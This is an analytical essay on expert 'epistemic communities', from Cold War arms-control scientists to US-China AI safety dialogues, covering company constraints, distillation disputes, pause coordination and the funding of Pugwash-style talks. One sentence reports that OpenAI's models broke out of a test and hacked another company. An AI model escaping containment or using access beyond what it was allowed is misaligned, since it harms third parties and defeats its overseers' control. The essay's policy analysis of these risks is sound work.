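Haas also proposes a test to distinguish an epistemic community from an interest group. If new evidence undermined their causal beliefs, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, whereas an interest group would continue. The climate scientists who published milder estimates of nuclear winter in 1986 partly met this test, since they weakened an argument for disarmament that their own field had supplied.

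Such a group gains influence in four steps. First, leaders face a problem they do not understand, such as damage to the ozone layer. A crisis makes them readier to ask for help, because they can no longer tell which policy serves their interests or who their allies will be. Second, they consult the experts, who explain causes, point out side effects and rule out some options. Third, members of the community take posts in ministries and on advisory or regulatory bodies, where their ideas can outlast the crisis. Fourth, the ideas spread abroad through journals, conferences and personal contacts, and through governments that have accepted them and try to persuade others.

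Haas says that the experts supply knowledge they agree on, which may turn out to be false. Their agreement can also discourage cooperation. When governments were discussing how to manage international commodity trade, the experts came to agree that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and the effort collapsed.

### Adler's American arms controllers

In the same issue of the journal, *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) argued that an American epistemic community was key to creating the international practice of nuclear arms control. The community consisted of scientists and strategists at universities such as Harvard and MIT and at RAND, a think tank that worked mainly for the Air Force. In 1961 two of its members, Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, listed the aims of arms control as making war less likely, limiting its violence if it came, and reducing the cost of preparing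 for it. Enemies could pursue all three while keeping their weapons, which made arms control easier for a government to accept than disarmament.

Members of the group then joined the US government. Kennedy made Jerome Wiesner his science adviser in 1961 and brought Carl Kaysen into the White House, and that September Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Adler thinks leaders gave theory unusual weight because nobody had experienced a war between two nuclear powers. In the last stage, the Americans took their ideas to the Soviet Union, and the two governments wrote them into the ABM Treaty. Adler describes this as a kind of evolution, in which politicians select some ideas from many, institutions preserve them, and other countries adopt them.

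The evidence is strongest for the first stage, since the members published their ideas and many of them knew each other. The second stage was less complete than it appears in this outline. The community persuaded McNamara, the defence secretary, but could not stop the ABM programme. Three months after arguing against ABMs at Glassboro, he announced that the United States would build some. The evidence for the third stage, the persuasion of Soviet leaders, is mostly circumstantial.

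Adler also found that the community was made up of several factions with enough common ground to work together against their rivals. Donald Brennan, who edited one of its founding books in 1961, later argued for missile defence and popularised the acronym MAD, for mutual assured destruction, to mock the policy of leaving cities undefended. He had rejected the causal belief at the centre of the ABM Treaty. If the community in Adler's model case could influence policy despite that disagreement, a group of experts can do so with less agreement than Haas's definition seems to require.

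### Who chooses the experts

Leaders can pick the experts who suit them. Reagan already hoped for a way to stop Soviet missiles, and Teller encouraged him to think that physicists could provide one. Haas accepts that politicians often seek advice to justify what they have already decided, and that they can blame the advisers if the policy fails. But he argues that experts hired for political reasons sometimes steer a policy towards aims their employers did not have.

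That reply is strongest when a leader has not made up his mind. Gorbachev took office with clear ideas about domestic reform but few firm ones about military security, so advisers had room to influence him. Haas also reports that earlier studies of American policymaking found scientists had only slight, temporary influence. When the experts split into factions, politicians tended to decide on political grounds.

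Influence also depends on how a state is organised. The German political scientist Thomas Risse-Kappen argued this in 1994 by tracing how three countries received the idea of "common security", which meant that neither bloc could be safe unless the other felt safe too. Egon Bahr, a West German Social Democrat, brought the idea to an international commission chaired by the former Swedish prime minister Olof Palme. The commission, whose Soviet member was Georgy Arbatov, published its report in 1982. In February 1986 Gorbachev told a party congress that security between the Soviet Union and the United States could "only be mutual", and he later acknowledged that his views were close to those of Palme and the Social Democrats.

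The idea had supporters in the Soviet Union, the United States and West Germany, but their results were very different. In Moscow they needed to persuade the top leader. In Washington they gained access easily but had to build a coalition, and the administration responded cautiously to Gorbachev. The West German Social Democrats had adopted the idea years before Gorbachev took power, and West Germany welcomed his policies enthusiastically. The comparison is useful because it follows the same idea through different political systems. But West Germany was also on the front line and stood to gain more than the United States from better relations, so its institutions cannot explain the whole difference.

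*The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista 1995) compares the Soviet Union before and after 1989, when political reform weakened the scientists' advantage. Studying one country over time avoids the problem of comparing West Germany with America, although the Soviet economy and empire were breaking up during the same period.

These findings add to Haas's theory more than they refute it. He says that experts need a place in government, and Risse-Kappen and Evangelista explain why the same place can give experts much more influence in one country than in another.

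### Soviet decline and military pressure

A more damaging objection is that Soviet leaders would have changed course without any new ideas. In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) argue that the Soviet Union was under much greater economic pressure in the 1980s than earlier writers had assumed. It was falling behind its rivals, and changes in how companies organised production around the world made isolation from the West more costly. They conclude that the new ideas had an effect largely because of these pressures. If they are right, a government that can no longer afford a rivalry will look for reasons to end it and will find someone to supply them.

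To separate the two explanations, Brooks and Wohlforth examine hard-line Soviet officials, who faced the same economic facts as Gorbachev but resisted the new thinking. If these officials also accepted the need to retreat, the new thinking was probably not what made retreat necessary. The test is sensible, but it is better suited to showing whether the Soviet Union would pull back than how.

The details of Gorbachev's policy are harder to explain by economic decline alone. China's leaders, who also faced serious economic problems, reformed the economy while keeping a repressive political system. Gorbachev could have returned to the limited arms control of the 1970s, which would also have saved money. Instead, he accepted inspectors on Soviet soil and cut his conventional forces by more than he asked of the West, as Western supporters of common security had recommended. Brooks and Wohlforth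 themselves accept that economic pressure never fully determines a policy and that ideas help settle what remains uncertain.

Others give the credit to Reagan's military build-up. But the Soviet leaders who first faced it, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, responded by walking out of arms talks in 1983 and speeding up the deployment of new missiles. The Soviet economy was already in trouble. Some Soviet reformers later said that American pressure had made their work harder, although they had reason to play down its effect.

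Soviet decline therefore probably explains more of the end of the Cold War than the scientists do. It explains less about the ABM Treaty, Adler's own case, which the Soviet Union signed while its arsenal was catching up with the American one. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to repeat the experience with China, because the largest Soviet concessions came from a country in decline.

### Successes and failures

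Researchers may also have chosen their cases because those cases ended well. If they start from a treaty and look backwards, they will nearly always find experts who recommended it, but they are more likely to miss experts who recommended treaties that nobody signed. A study of one case cannot show how often expert groups fail, yet Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complains that most of the research has dealt with single cases and with groups of scientists.

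Haas's special issue did acknowledge some limits to experts' influence. It attempted to compare countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not. In his study of the economic settlement after the Second World War, John Ikenberry found that experts could agree only on matters away from the main political fights. Haas also cites research in which governments examined the same evidence about a pesticide but regulated it differently.

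Expert networks have also had disappointing results in nuclear policy. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a thesis at American University, looks at three kinds of programme on which the United States and Russia cooperated in the 1990s, with support from a network of scientists and strategists of the kind Haas and Adler described. Many of the programmes eventually faltered, even though these scientists had better access to each other than their predecessors in the 1960s. A strong network can therefore help to start cooperation but fail to sustain it when relations between the governments worsen.

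### AI safety researchers and the four elements

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, applied the theory to military AI in 2019. Drawing on Adler, he argued that organised communities of experts could help bring about arms control for AI, as they had for nuclear weapons. He wrote before ChatGPT was released, and focused more on weapons than on systems that might escape human control. In *International AI safety dialogues* (2023), Guest, Aird and Heide cited him when they recommended meetings between American and Chinese specialists. *The emergence of cooperation*, an Effective Altruism Forum post with the same title as the Adler article it shares, likens the nuclear strategists to the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI safety. Some people who want to influence AI policy therefore already see themselves in Adler's account, so it is worth asking whether it fits them.

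On **values**, researchers in both countries agree that people should stay in control of AI, but they disagree about what to give up for that control. The Americans are at least as divided among themselves as they are from the Chinese. Some want governments to stop the race to superintelligence, while others work on safety inside the companies that are racing. In China, Yi Zeng fears human extinction, while Cai Cuihong worries about needless restrictions on civilian AI.

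AI researchers share more causal beliefs about how models behave than about where AI development will lead. The Singapore Consensus covers how models behave, but researchers still dispute how likely loss of control is. The opponents of ABMs had a short argument that led to a specific remedy, whereas AI researchers agree only on the first steps of theirs.

The **tests of validity** are weaker still. Researchers in Beijing and California can usually agree on whether someone has done a test properly, but have no agreed standard for how much evidence would show that a model is safe. This is how METR could agree with Anthropic's conclusion about risk without agreeing with the argument for it. Arms controllers could not test their theories by experiment either, but they managed with calculations whose assumptions both sides could examine. AI safety experts have few calculations they trust in the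 same way.

Chinese and American researchers have hardly any common **policy enterprise**. The Singapore contributors avoided policy altogether, including the awkward question of open-weight models, and American researchers disagree among themselves about whether to slow AI down. Researchers from the two countries come closest to agreeing on testing models before release and exchanging information about incidents, which are real aims but much smaller than preventing loss of control.

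In Haas's terms, AI researchers as a whole are a profession, because they share methods but not values. The people most alarmed by AI resemble a social movement, because they share a cause but explain the danger differently. A smaller group, with members in both the United States and China, agrees on enough of the science and the aims to count as an epistemic community on narrow questions such as model testing. No such community exists within either country, or across the two, on whether to slow AI down.

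### Persuading governments at home

The American arms control experts Adler studied had a following in Washington before their ideas reached Moscow. American AI safety researchers also have a foothold in Washington. The Biden administration set up an AI Safety Institute to test models, and the Trump administration kept it but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. That September, the center published an evaluation that rated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek as less capable and less secure than American ones. Officials evidently found the testers' skills useful, but used them to compare American models with a rival's. The government consults the researchers, but they have not persuaded it of the need for restraint, and Trump still opposes strong regulation.

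The Chinese government has adopted more of the researchers' language. In September 2025 a new version of its AI safety framework, which research institutes and companies helped to draft, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Xi used similar words in July 2026. But the government was also promoting AI throughout the economy. Outsiders cannot tell how far the scientists persuaded the leaders and how far the leaders chose scientists whose warnings suited them. China's safety researchers may be more persuasive at home than America's, or Chinese officials may find it easier than American officials do to endorse a principle that does not yet restrict anyone.

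Neither country has an expert community like the one that entered Kennedy's government in 1961 with an agreed programme. Participants in the AI dialogues are trying to build agreement between the two countries before experts have secured much agreement within either. This is compatible with Haas's theory, since he thinks a community that spans several countries can have a more lasting influence than a national one. But working in this order carries a risk. Guest and colleagues warn that outsiders may see participants as dealing improperly with an adversary, which could damage their careers and make their own governments less willing to listen. They suggest also inviting people from other countries, so that the meetings look less like private diplomacy between Americans and Chinese.

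## State weapons scientists and company AI researchers

A participant's usefulness to a dialogue depends on what they know, whom they answer to, what they are allowed to say and what they can get done at home. The physicists in the nuclear talks mostly advised governments that owned the weapons, whereas the people who know most about frontier AI models work for the companies that own them.

| Participant | Knows | Answers to | May say | Can deliver |
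|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet physicist | Weapons or related physics | The Academy and the party | What officials allow | A hearing with the weapons' owner |
| American physicist | Weapons and how Washington works | An employer, and the government on secrets | Any opinion, no secrets | Advice to the owner, and public pressure |
| American AI company executive | Unreleased models | A board and investors | What the company and the law allow | Changes at one company |
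| Chinese AI professor | Published research | A state university and the party | What officials allow | Advice to officials |
| Chinese AI company founder | Unreleased models | Investors and the party | Little, especially abroad | Changes at one company, if officials agree |

### Four physicists

Richard Garwin turned the idea for a hydrogen bomb into a working design in 1951, at age 23. He joined IBM the next year, so he too was a company employee for most of the Cold War. But IBM did not sell nuclear weapons, and it let him spend part of his time advising the government. He was free to oppose a president. In 1970, while on Nixon's science advisory committee, he testified to Congress against a supersonic airliner that Nixon wanted. Nixon abolished the committee in 1973, probably in part because of such disagreements.

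During the Second World War, Wolfgang Panofsky developed instruments to measure the blast of the atomic bomb. He later ran a US government-funded particle physics laboratory at Stanford. In 1959 he led the American scientists at official talks in Geneva on detecting nuclear tests in space, and in the 1980s he chaired CISAC, the National Academy of Sciences' committee for meeting Soviet scientists. He understood both the physics and what American negotiators could use.

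Lev Artsimovich separated uranium for the Soviet bomb before he took charge of the country's research on fusion power. He also headed the physicists' division of the Academy of Sciences. In 1969 he let a British team bring a laser to Moscow to check his claim that a Soviet machine had produced far hotter gas than Western ones. The measurements confirmed it, and American laboratories began to copy the design. The visit was possible because both blocs had declassified most fusion research in the 1950s.

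Roald Sagdeev, who had worked under Artsimovich, directed the Soviet Space Research Institute from 1973 to 1988. The institute was civilian but depended on the ministry that built the country's missiles. He put an American dust detector on the Soviet probes that flew past Halley's Comet in 1986, and he advised Gorbachev at summits. Like Artsimovich, he could offer foreigners a lot as long as his superiors agreed.

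"Weapons scientists" is a loose name for the group, since only Garwin had designed a bomb. All of them had a government that would listen to their advice and could act on it. Private contractors built the American missiles and lobbied for them, but the government was their only customer and could cancel the orders.

### The people who build AI

Dario Amodei, who began his career as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014, runs Anthropic and so can give orders to a company that owns a frontier model. He answers to a board and, since Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, to the stock market, although the company's legal form lets it weigh a public mission against profit. He also has better access to heads of government than Panofsky had. Tanner and colleagues report that leaders at the G7 summit in June 2026 discussed AI over a working lunch with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google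 DeepMind and others.

His Chinese counterparts seldom come to such meetings. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua holds two American doctorates and taught at Princeton before he moved to Beijing in 2004. He can explain a danger to officials but does not control a leading model. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, controls one. He attended a meeting of business leaders with Xi in February 2025. That month he turned down an invitation to an AI summit in Paris, according to the *Wall Street Journal*.

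The newspaper reported soon afterwards that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States. The authorities feared that travellers might reveal confidential information or that the Americans might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. Anyone who went anyway had to report the plan beforehand and tell officials afterwards whom they had met. Soviet scientists who attended Pugwash followed much the same rules, but Moscow, unlike Beijing, was sending people it wanted to be heard abroad.

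### What company staff may discuss

Physicists with security clearances knew roughly what they could not discuss, because the government had marked the documents secret. AI researchers have to deal with at least three sets of rules.

Trade secret law is the most familiar limit on what company AI researchers can share. A company can sue an employee who reveals how it trains its models, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges against someone who passes such information to a Chinese firm. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on such charges, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

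American export controls can apply even to a conversation, because showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen can count as exporting it, even in an office in California. Published research is generally exempt. The rules can also change quickly. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes how Anthropic released its Fable 5 model on 9 June and withdrew it after the government restricted foreign access three days later. The government has since lifted the controls on Fable 5, but in July, when the paper was written, it still limited the stronger Mythos 5 to approved American users. A safety researcher at Anthropic could hardly have invited a colleague from Beijing to test that model. Amodei had already refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to an earlier version of Mythos.

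Competition law can forbid the result that a dialogue is meant to produce. American courts are very suspicious of rivals who agree to limit what they sell. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists ways to cooperate that might reduce the danger from AI, including joint testing, sharing accident reports and agreeing to pause if a model crosses a safety threshold. Courts could see a pause as a restriction on output and a division of research as a division of the market, and accident reports could reveal commercial plans. Felstead thinks that even an unfounded fear of prosecution may stop companies from cooperating.

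The fear had some foundation by September 2026, when plaintiffs accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. They argued that this could harm paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) earlier that month, the lawmakers behind three state AI laws had urged the companies to work together to slow development.

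AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. On the left, Hanley and Rao (2026) called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The suspicion is reasonable, because a pause agreed by the leading companies would also protect their lead. But Soviet and American physicists did not need a legal exemption to agree that both countries should build fewer missiles.

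### Geneva, 2023

In July and October 2023, people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met privately with Chinese experts in Geneva to discuss the risks of AI and encourage spending on safety research. The Shaikh Group, a mediation organisation that works mainly on conflicts in the Middle East, convened the meetings. The *Financial Times* revealed them in January 2024 and, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tech and geopolitics*, reported that governments knew about them.

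The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and state-backed institutions. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part, according to Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*. DailyAI reports that Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not attend. Only the Western side could therefore speak for several companies building frontier models. If the two sides had agreed on a safety test, OpenAI could have adopted it the next week, while the Tsinghua professors would have had to persuade companies that had not taken part. The professors may have been better placed to reach officials. No published evidence links the talks to a decision by any company or government.

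### Geneva, 2024

The first official AI talks, held in the same city in May 2024, had a different mismatch. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, says the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its limits on chip exports. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reports that the Chinese also suggested joint research projects, which the Americans were reluctant to consider. Camp and Bachman (2025) note in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* that, in their statements afterwards, the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American restrictions.

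The contrast between experts and diplomats is slightly overstated. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) shows that China's delegation also included its science and industry ministries and its internet regulator. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, who led the American team, were foreign policy specialists rather than AI researchers. The Geneva experts of 1958 were mismatched too, since the Soviet scientists brought a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, and the Western scientists did not. The two sides still agreed on a monitoring network because their governments had given them a common task, which the 2024 delegations lacked.

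Singer recommends that American officials consult company experts. More of them would have helped with the technical questions, but they would also have brought their employers' interests. Chhabra later joined Anthropic. In Senate testimony in December 2025, he called access to advanced chips the most important factor that might let the Chinese Communist Party catch up (Chhabra 2025). He also said Anthropic refused to serve any company with majority Chinese ownership. Chinese officials who want the chip limits lifted would have trouble seeing Anthropic as a neutral adviser on safety.

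Camp and Bachman find that people from industry and technical fields are underrepresented in the unofficial dialogues as well. They work for Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and propose that it help fill the gap, so they have an interest in this finding. But Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, also thinks that much of the essential expertise is outside government. He asked seven former officials who had negotiated with China and six people from unofficial AI talks or AI safety work to rate twelve possible topics. Both groups thought cooperation was valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics, nuclear risk and using AI to repair open-source software, a better than even chance of progress. The AI group was more hopeful about nearly everything. Thirteen people whom Kimmel found mainly through his own contacts cannot represent either profession, but the people who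 understand AI best may not know how often talks with China collapse.

### Training on a rival's answers

Trust between the companies themselves is also low. Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and uses the replies as training examples, without needing to see the model's weights. Developers everywhere use the method on their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing ones.

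Just Security reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. On 8 September the FBI and two other American security agencies accused those three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, of distillation. Their advisory, quoted by CyberScoop, called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that the advisory also said the Chinese government probably knew.

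China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded. The commerce ministry said distillation was a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms, as Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. In July Beijing had itself accused American companies of training on Chinese examples, according to AFP's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). Nobody outside the companies can easily tell how much any model was trained on another's output, since Anthropic can count suspicious questions but cannot see what a Chinese developer did with the answers.

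The dispute makes private meetings harder, because an American who explains how to train a safer model may seem to be giving away what Chinese companies are accused of taking. It also complicates the common argument that China would overtake the United States if American companies slowed down. If Chinese companies depend on copying American models, slower American progress would give them less to copy. They would close some of the gap but would need their own advances to take the lead. If they do not, as Beijing insists, they could pull ahead, and the United States would need an agreement with them before it slowed down.

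### Whether companies could hold back

Many AI researchers say that their employers cannot slow down alone. On 28 July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked another company, employees of several AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories. The signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control. Because every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a pause, but they did not call for one.

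The statement had 1,324 signatures by early August, according to Willison (2026). Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes an early count that compared signatures with the number of staff on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, while SpaceX was conspicuously absent. The figures are rough and include many people who do not build models, but they suggest that the senior names were more united than the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the request, which was easy to endorse because it did not yet require either company to do anything.

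The companies have a harder problem than the two Cold War governments did because more parties must keep their word. If each party to a slowdown has a 90% chance of doing so, two governments will both comply 81% of the time, but twelve companies, six in each country, will all comply only 28% of the time. This calculation assumes that each company decides independently, but real companies watch each other, and one that suspects a rival of cheating may cheat too. If each government can bind its own companies by law, the agreement again depends on two parties, which is a good reason for the employees to have written to Washington.

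Companies can still take some steps alone. OpenAI paused its model training after the July incident, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He called this a substantial sacrifice, given that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones.

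Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law that would go further, with risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and speed limits on AI that builds better AI. Its waiting period might be 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the one Anthropic has imposed on itself. The difference suggests roughly how much restraint a company will risk while its competitors are free to carry on. The law would still fall well short of a pause, which Amodei rejects partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

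*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals had a cool reception outside Anthropic. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had already objected in September that his company was winning the race it wanted to regulate. Garwin's critics could not make a similar objection to his advice, because he had no commercial stake in the hydrogen bomb.

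### Faster than a treaty

Companies have a clear advantage over states because they can change their practices without a treaty. Official talks on a test ban began in 1958 and took five years to produce a partial one. Amodei promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and by the end of November some had started. He argues that rivals copy such practices to attract staff. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He is describing his own success, but the mechanism is plausible because AI companies compete fiercely for a few thousand researchers.

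Some safety practices have also spread between American and Chinese AI developers without governments having to negotiate it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the Chinese company Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) signed the same safety commitments as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It is one of the six firms that Washington accuses of distillation. Singer reports that the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found its results similar to his company's.

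A company can quickly drop a promise. Several companies that signed the Seoul commitments missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing their safety plans. That same month, Google removed from its principles a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons. By contrast, the United States had to give six months' notice before leaving the ABM Treaty, giving other governments time to object.

AI researchers in the two countries also know each other better than the physicists did. Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua spent 16 years at Microsoft before he became president of the Chinese search company Baidu. In 2015 four researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing published a way to train much deeper neural networks, and developers in both countries still use it. Such ties help less with the newest systems, because companies have become more secretive. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the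 model's size and training method, citing safety and competition.

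## Who pays for the talks

The leading AI companies could easily afford to bring a few dozen scientists together for a week, but Chinese guests might suspect them of trying to slow competitors. If the American government paid, the meeting would look like official diplomacy. Organisers have therefore relied mainly on private donors, as their Western predecessors did in the Cold War. A private donor can act within weeks, needs no minister's approval and may keep paying through years of meetings that produce nothing. But the talks depend on that donor's reputation, interests and continued goodwill.

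### Cyrus Eaton

A few days after Russell read out his manifesto in July 1955, Cyrus Eaton offered to pay for the conference it called for, on condition that the scientists met at his lodge in Pugwash. Russell's group turned down both Eaton and the Greek shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis, who wanted them to meet in Monte Carlo. The group preferred New Delhi, but the Suez crisis of 1956 made travel there too uncertain, so it accepted Eaton's offer.

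Sachse (2020), in *Patronage Impossible*, shows how much the scientists came to rely on Eaton. He alone paid for the first two conferences, and his assistant, Betty Royon, ran the office. At the second, she and her helpers processed nearly 1,000 pages, working through the night so that everyone could read a record of the day's discussion the next morning. In 1958 the Austrian government paid for the third conference, but the Americans still had to raise the money for their own fares. About a dozen donors gave $24,000, including $10,000 from Eaton. The scientists did without his money and staff at Baden, near Vienna, in June 1959, and Rotblat thought that poor organisation had probably made the meeting less effective. Two months later they met in Pugwash again, as Eaton's guests.

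Eaton had made his fortune in coal, steel and railways, and he trusted Khrushchev. In May 1958 he said on American television that surveillance in the United States was more extensive than the Gestapo's had been. Two years later he chatted with Khrushchev for 20 minutes in front of the cameras at a Paris airport, just after Khrushchev had walked out of a summit in the city. Eaton received the Lenin Peace Prize that summer. He also pressed the scientists to endorse Khrushchev's plan for general disarmament, but they refused. In the autumn of 1960 three American leaders of Pugwash announced in a public letter that Eaton would no longer pay for conferences and could attend only as a guest.

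Eaton's reputation did harm Pugwash in Washington. Newspapers treated the scientists' conferences as his, and Senate investigators later made him a main target of their report on Pugwash. The Ford Foundation refused to support Pugwash in early 1960, partly because it seemed too political and partly because Eaton already seemed to be paying. The presidential election also caused problems. Several Americans withdrew from a conference planned for Moscow that September because they feared attacks at home for going there during the campaign. Kennedy won the election within weeks of the public letter, so the White House probably became warmer toward Pugwash more because of Kennedy than because of Eaton's removal.

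The Soviet members of the organising committee never saw much harm in Eaton, whom their government admired. His politics may have helped in Beijing too, since a Chinese scholar had attended one of his own gatherings at the lodge in 1956. Pugwash was trying to look less pro-Soviet, but the committee also agreed to replace Royon as conference secretary in Moscow with the Soviet group's interpreter, Vladimir Pavlichenko, who worked for the KGB and would now handle the paperwork.

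### Ford, Kettering and the seismologists' donors

Without Eaton, Pugwash was usually short of money. Karnofsky quotes accounts of the American branch, which estimated in 1963 that it needed $50,000 a year, or about $410,000 in 2019 money. In most years it managed on roughly half that. In 1964 it took in $21,000 and spent all but $500. In October 1965 it had about $12,400 left, was expecting another $5,000, and faced $26,450 in costs. The Ford Foundation then helped, at one point giving about $20,000 a year. Each national group paid for its own members' travel, so a lack of money also affected which countries' scientists could take part.

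Ford had been quicker to support the Dartmouth Conferences. As Dartmouth Alumni Magazine reported, it financed the first in the autumn of 1960, months after turning Pugwash away. The conferences had President Eisenhower's blessing and, unlike Pugwash, did not involve Eaton. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, became Ford's president in 1966. At the White House he had opposed informal contacts with Soviet scientists when the outspoken physicist Leo Szilard proposed them, but at Ford he supported Doty's better-connected group. In 1973 the foundation set aside $4.5 million for university research and teaching on arms control, including $3 million for Harvard, where Doty ran the new centre. Ford's private money tended to go to people whom officials already trusted.

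The Kettering Foundation of Dayton, Ohio, founded by the inventor and former General Motors research head Charles Kettering, became the main American sponsor of the Dartmouth Conferences around 1970. The foundation mostly runs its own programmes instead of making grants, so the conferences did not have to compete for money every year. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up and other donors were losing interest, it put Harold Saunders in charge of its international work. Two years later he helped to start the dialogue in Tajikistan. A donor who wanted results from American and Soviet meetings would have had little reason to continue. But Kettering also helped to publish Voorhees's history of the conferences, so the standard account of their influence had support from their main sponsor.

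Private donors can act quickly, as they did for the seismic project of 1986. When Velikhov first suggested a private laboratory to detect nuclear explosions, he proposed asking for money from people and organisations "who are worried about the nuclear threat". The three foundations that backed Cochran's plan covered more than half of what NRDC expected to spend in the first year. Congress could hardly have approved the money in the six weeks between the agreement and the first station, and the Reagan administration opposed the test ban that the project was meant to support. The project also needed permission to export the seismometers, which the donors could not buy. Von Hippel and colleagues say that NRDC's chairman, Adrian DeWind, used his connections in the administration to speed up the approval.

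### The Soviet state

The Soviet scientists did not need to look for donors. The state-funded Academy of Sciences organised their part in Pugwash and offered to host the sixth conference in Moscow. The Soviet Peace Committee, an official body that presented itself as a citizens' group, sponsored the Soviet side of the early Dartmouth Conferences. Both bodies needed the leadership's approval. Sachse notes that Soviet members of the Pugwash committee attended only when their leaders allowed or asked them to.

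State money also influenced what the scientists wanted from the meetings. In 1959 Pugwash sent out 35,000 questionnaires about its future. The Academy handled the 5,000 that went to Soviet scientists, and 83% of them replied, compared with about 20% in the West. Soviet scientists overwhelmingly favoured large public meetings, which suited a government that saw Pugwash as part of a worldwide peace movement. Most Western respondents preferred small groups working on specific problems. Many Soviet scientists may have sincerely wanted large meetings, but a survey run by the body that employed or supervised them cannot show how many.

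### MacArthur's exit

The MacArthur Foundation in Chicago was for decades the largest private supporter of work on nuclear dangers. Ruth Adams, who had been at the first Pugwash conference, directed its programme on peace in the 1980s and gave out $133 million to 655 recipients in seven years. When the foundation announced in early 2021 that it would stop funding nuclear work, it was still providing, by its estimate, about 45% of philanthropic money for independent groups in the field. Other donors would have had to give about 80% more to replace that money.

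The MacArthur Foundation concentrated its nuclear grantmaking on reducing the world's use of highly enriched uranium and plutonium. The timing was unlucky because in 2018 Trump withdrew from the agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. Some years after the foundation chose this focus, a review concluded that the grantmaking would not reach its ambitious goals in the time allowed, according to the foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*. Outside evaluators found no clear path from the strategy to its intended results. MacArthur left the entire nuclear field, although the evaluators had not been asked to judge nuclear philanthropy as a whole.

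The MacArthur Foundation eased its exit from nuclear funding by committing $30 million for 2021 to 2023. Its *Nuclear Challenges* lists diplomatic dialogues among the work this money was meant to sustain, and the last grants went out in 2022. In Toma (2022), *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, the head of a network of donors still expected a funding gap of about $5 million a year, even counting newcomers such as Longview, which advises donors on reducing catastrophic risks. She argued that small, restricted grants could not replace large multi-year commitments, which let groups try new approaches.

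The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that had received MacArthur money, predictably called the decision a blow. Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down* offers a more telling comparison with other large programmes that MacArthur was closing at about the same time. Grantees said that the nuclear field had the worst problems because it had so few other donors.

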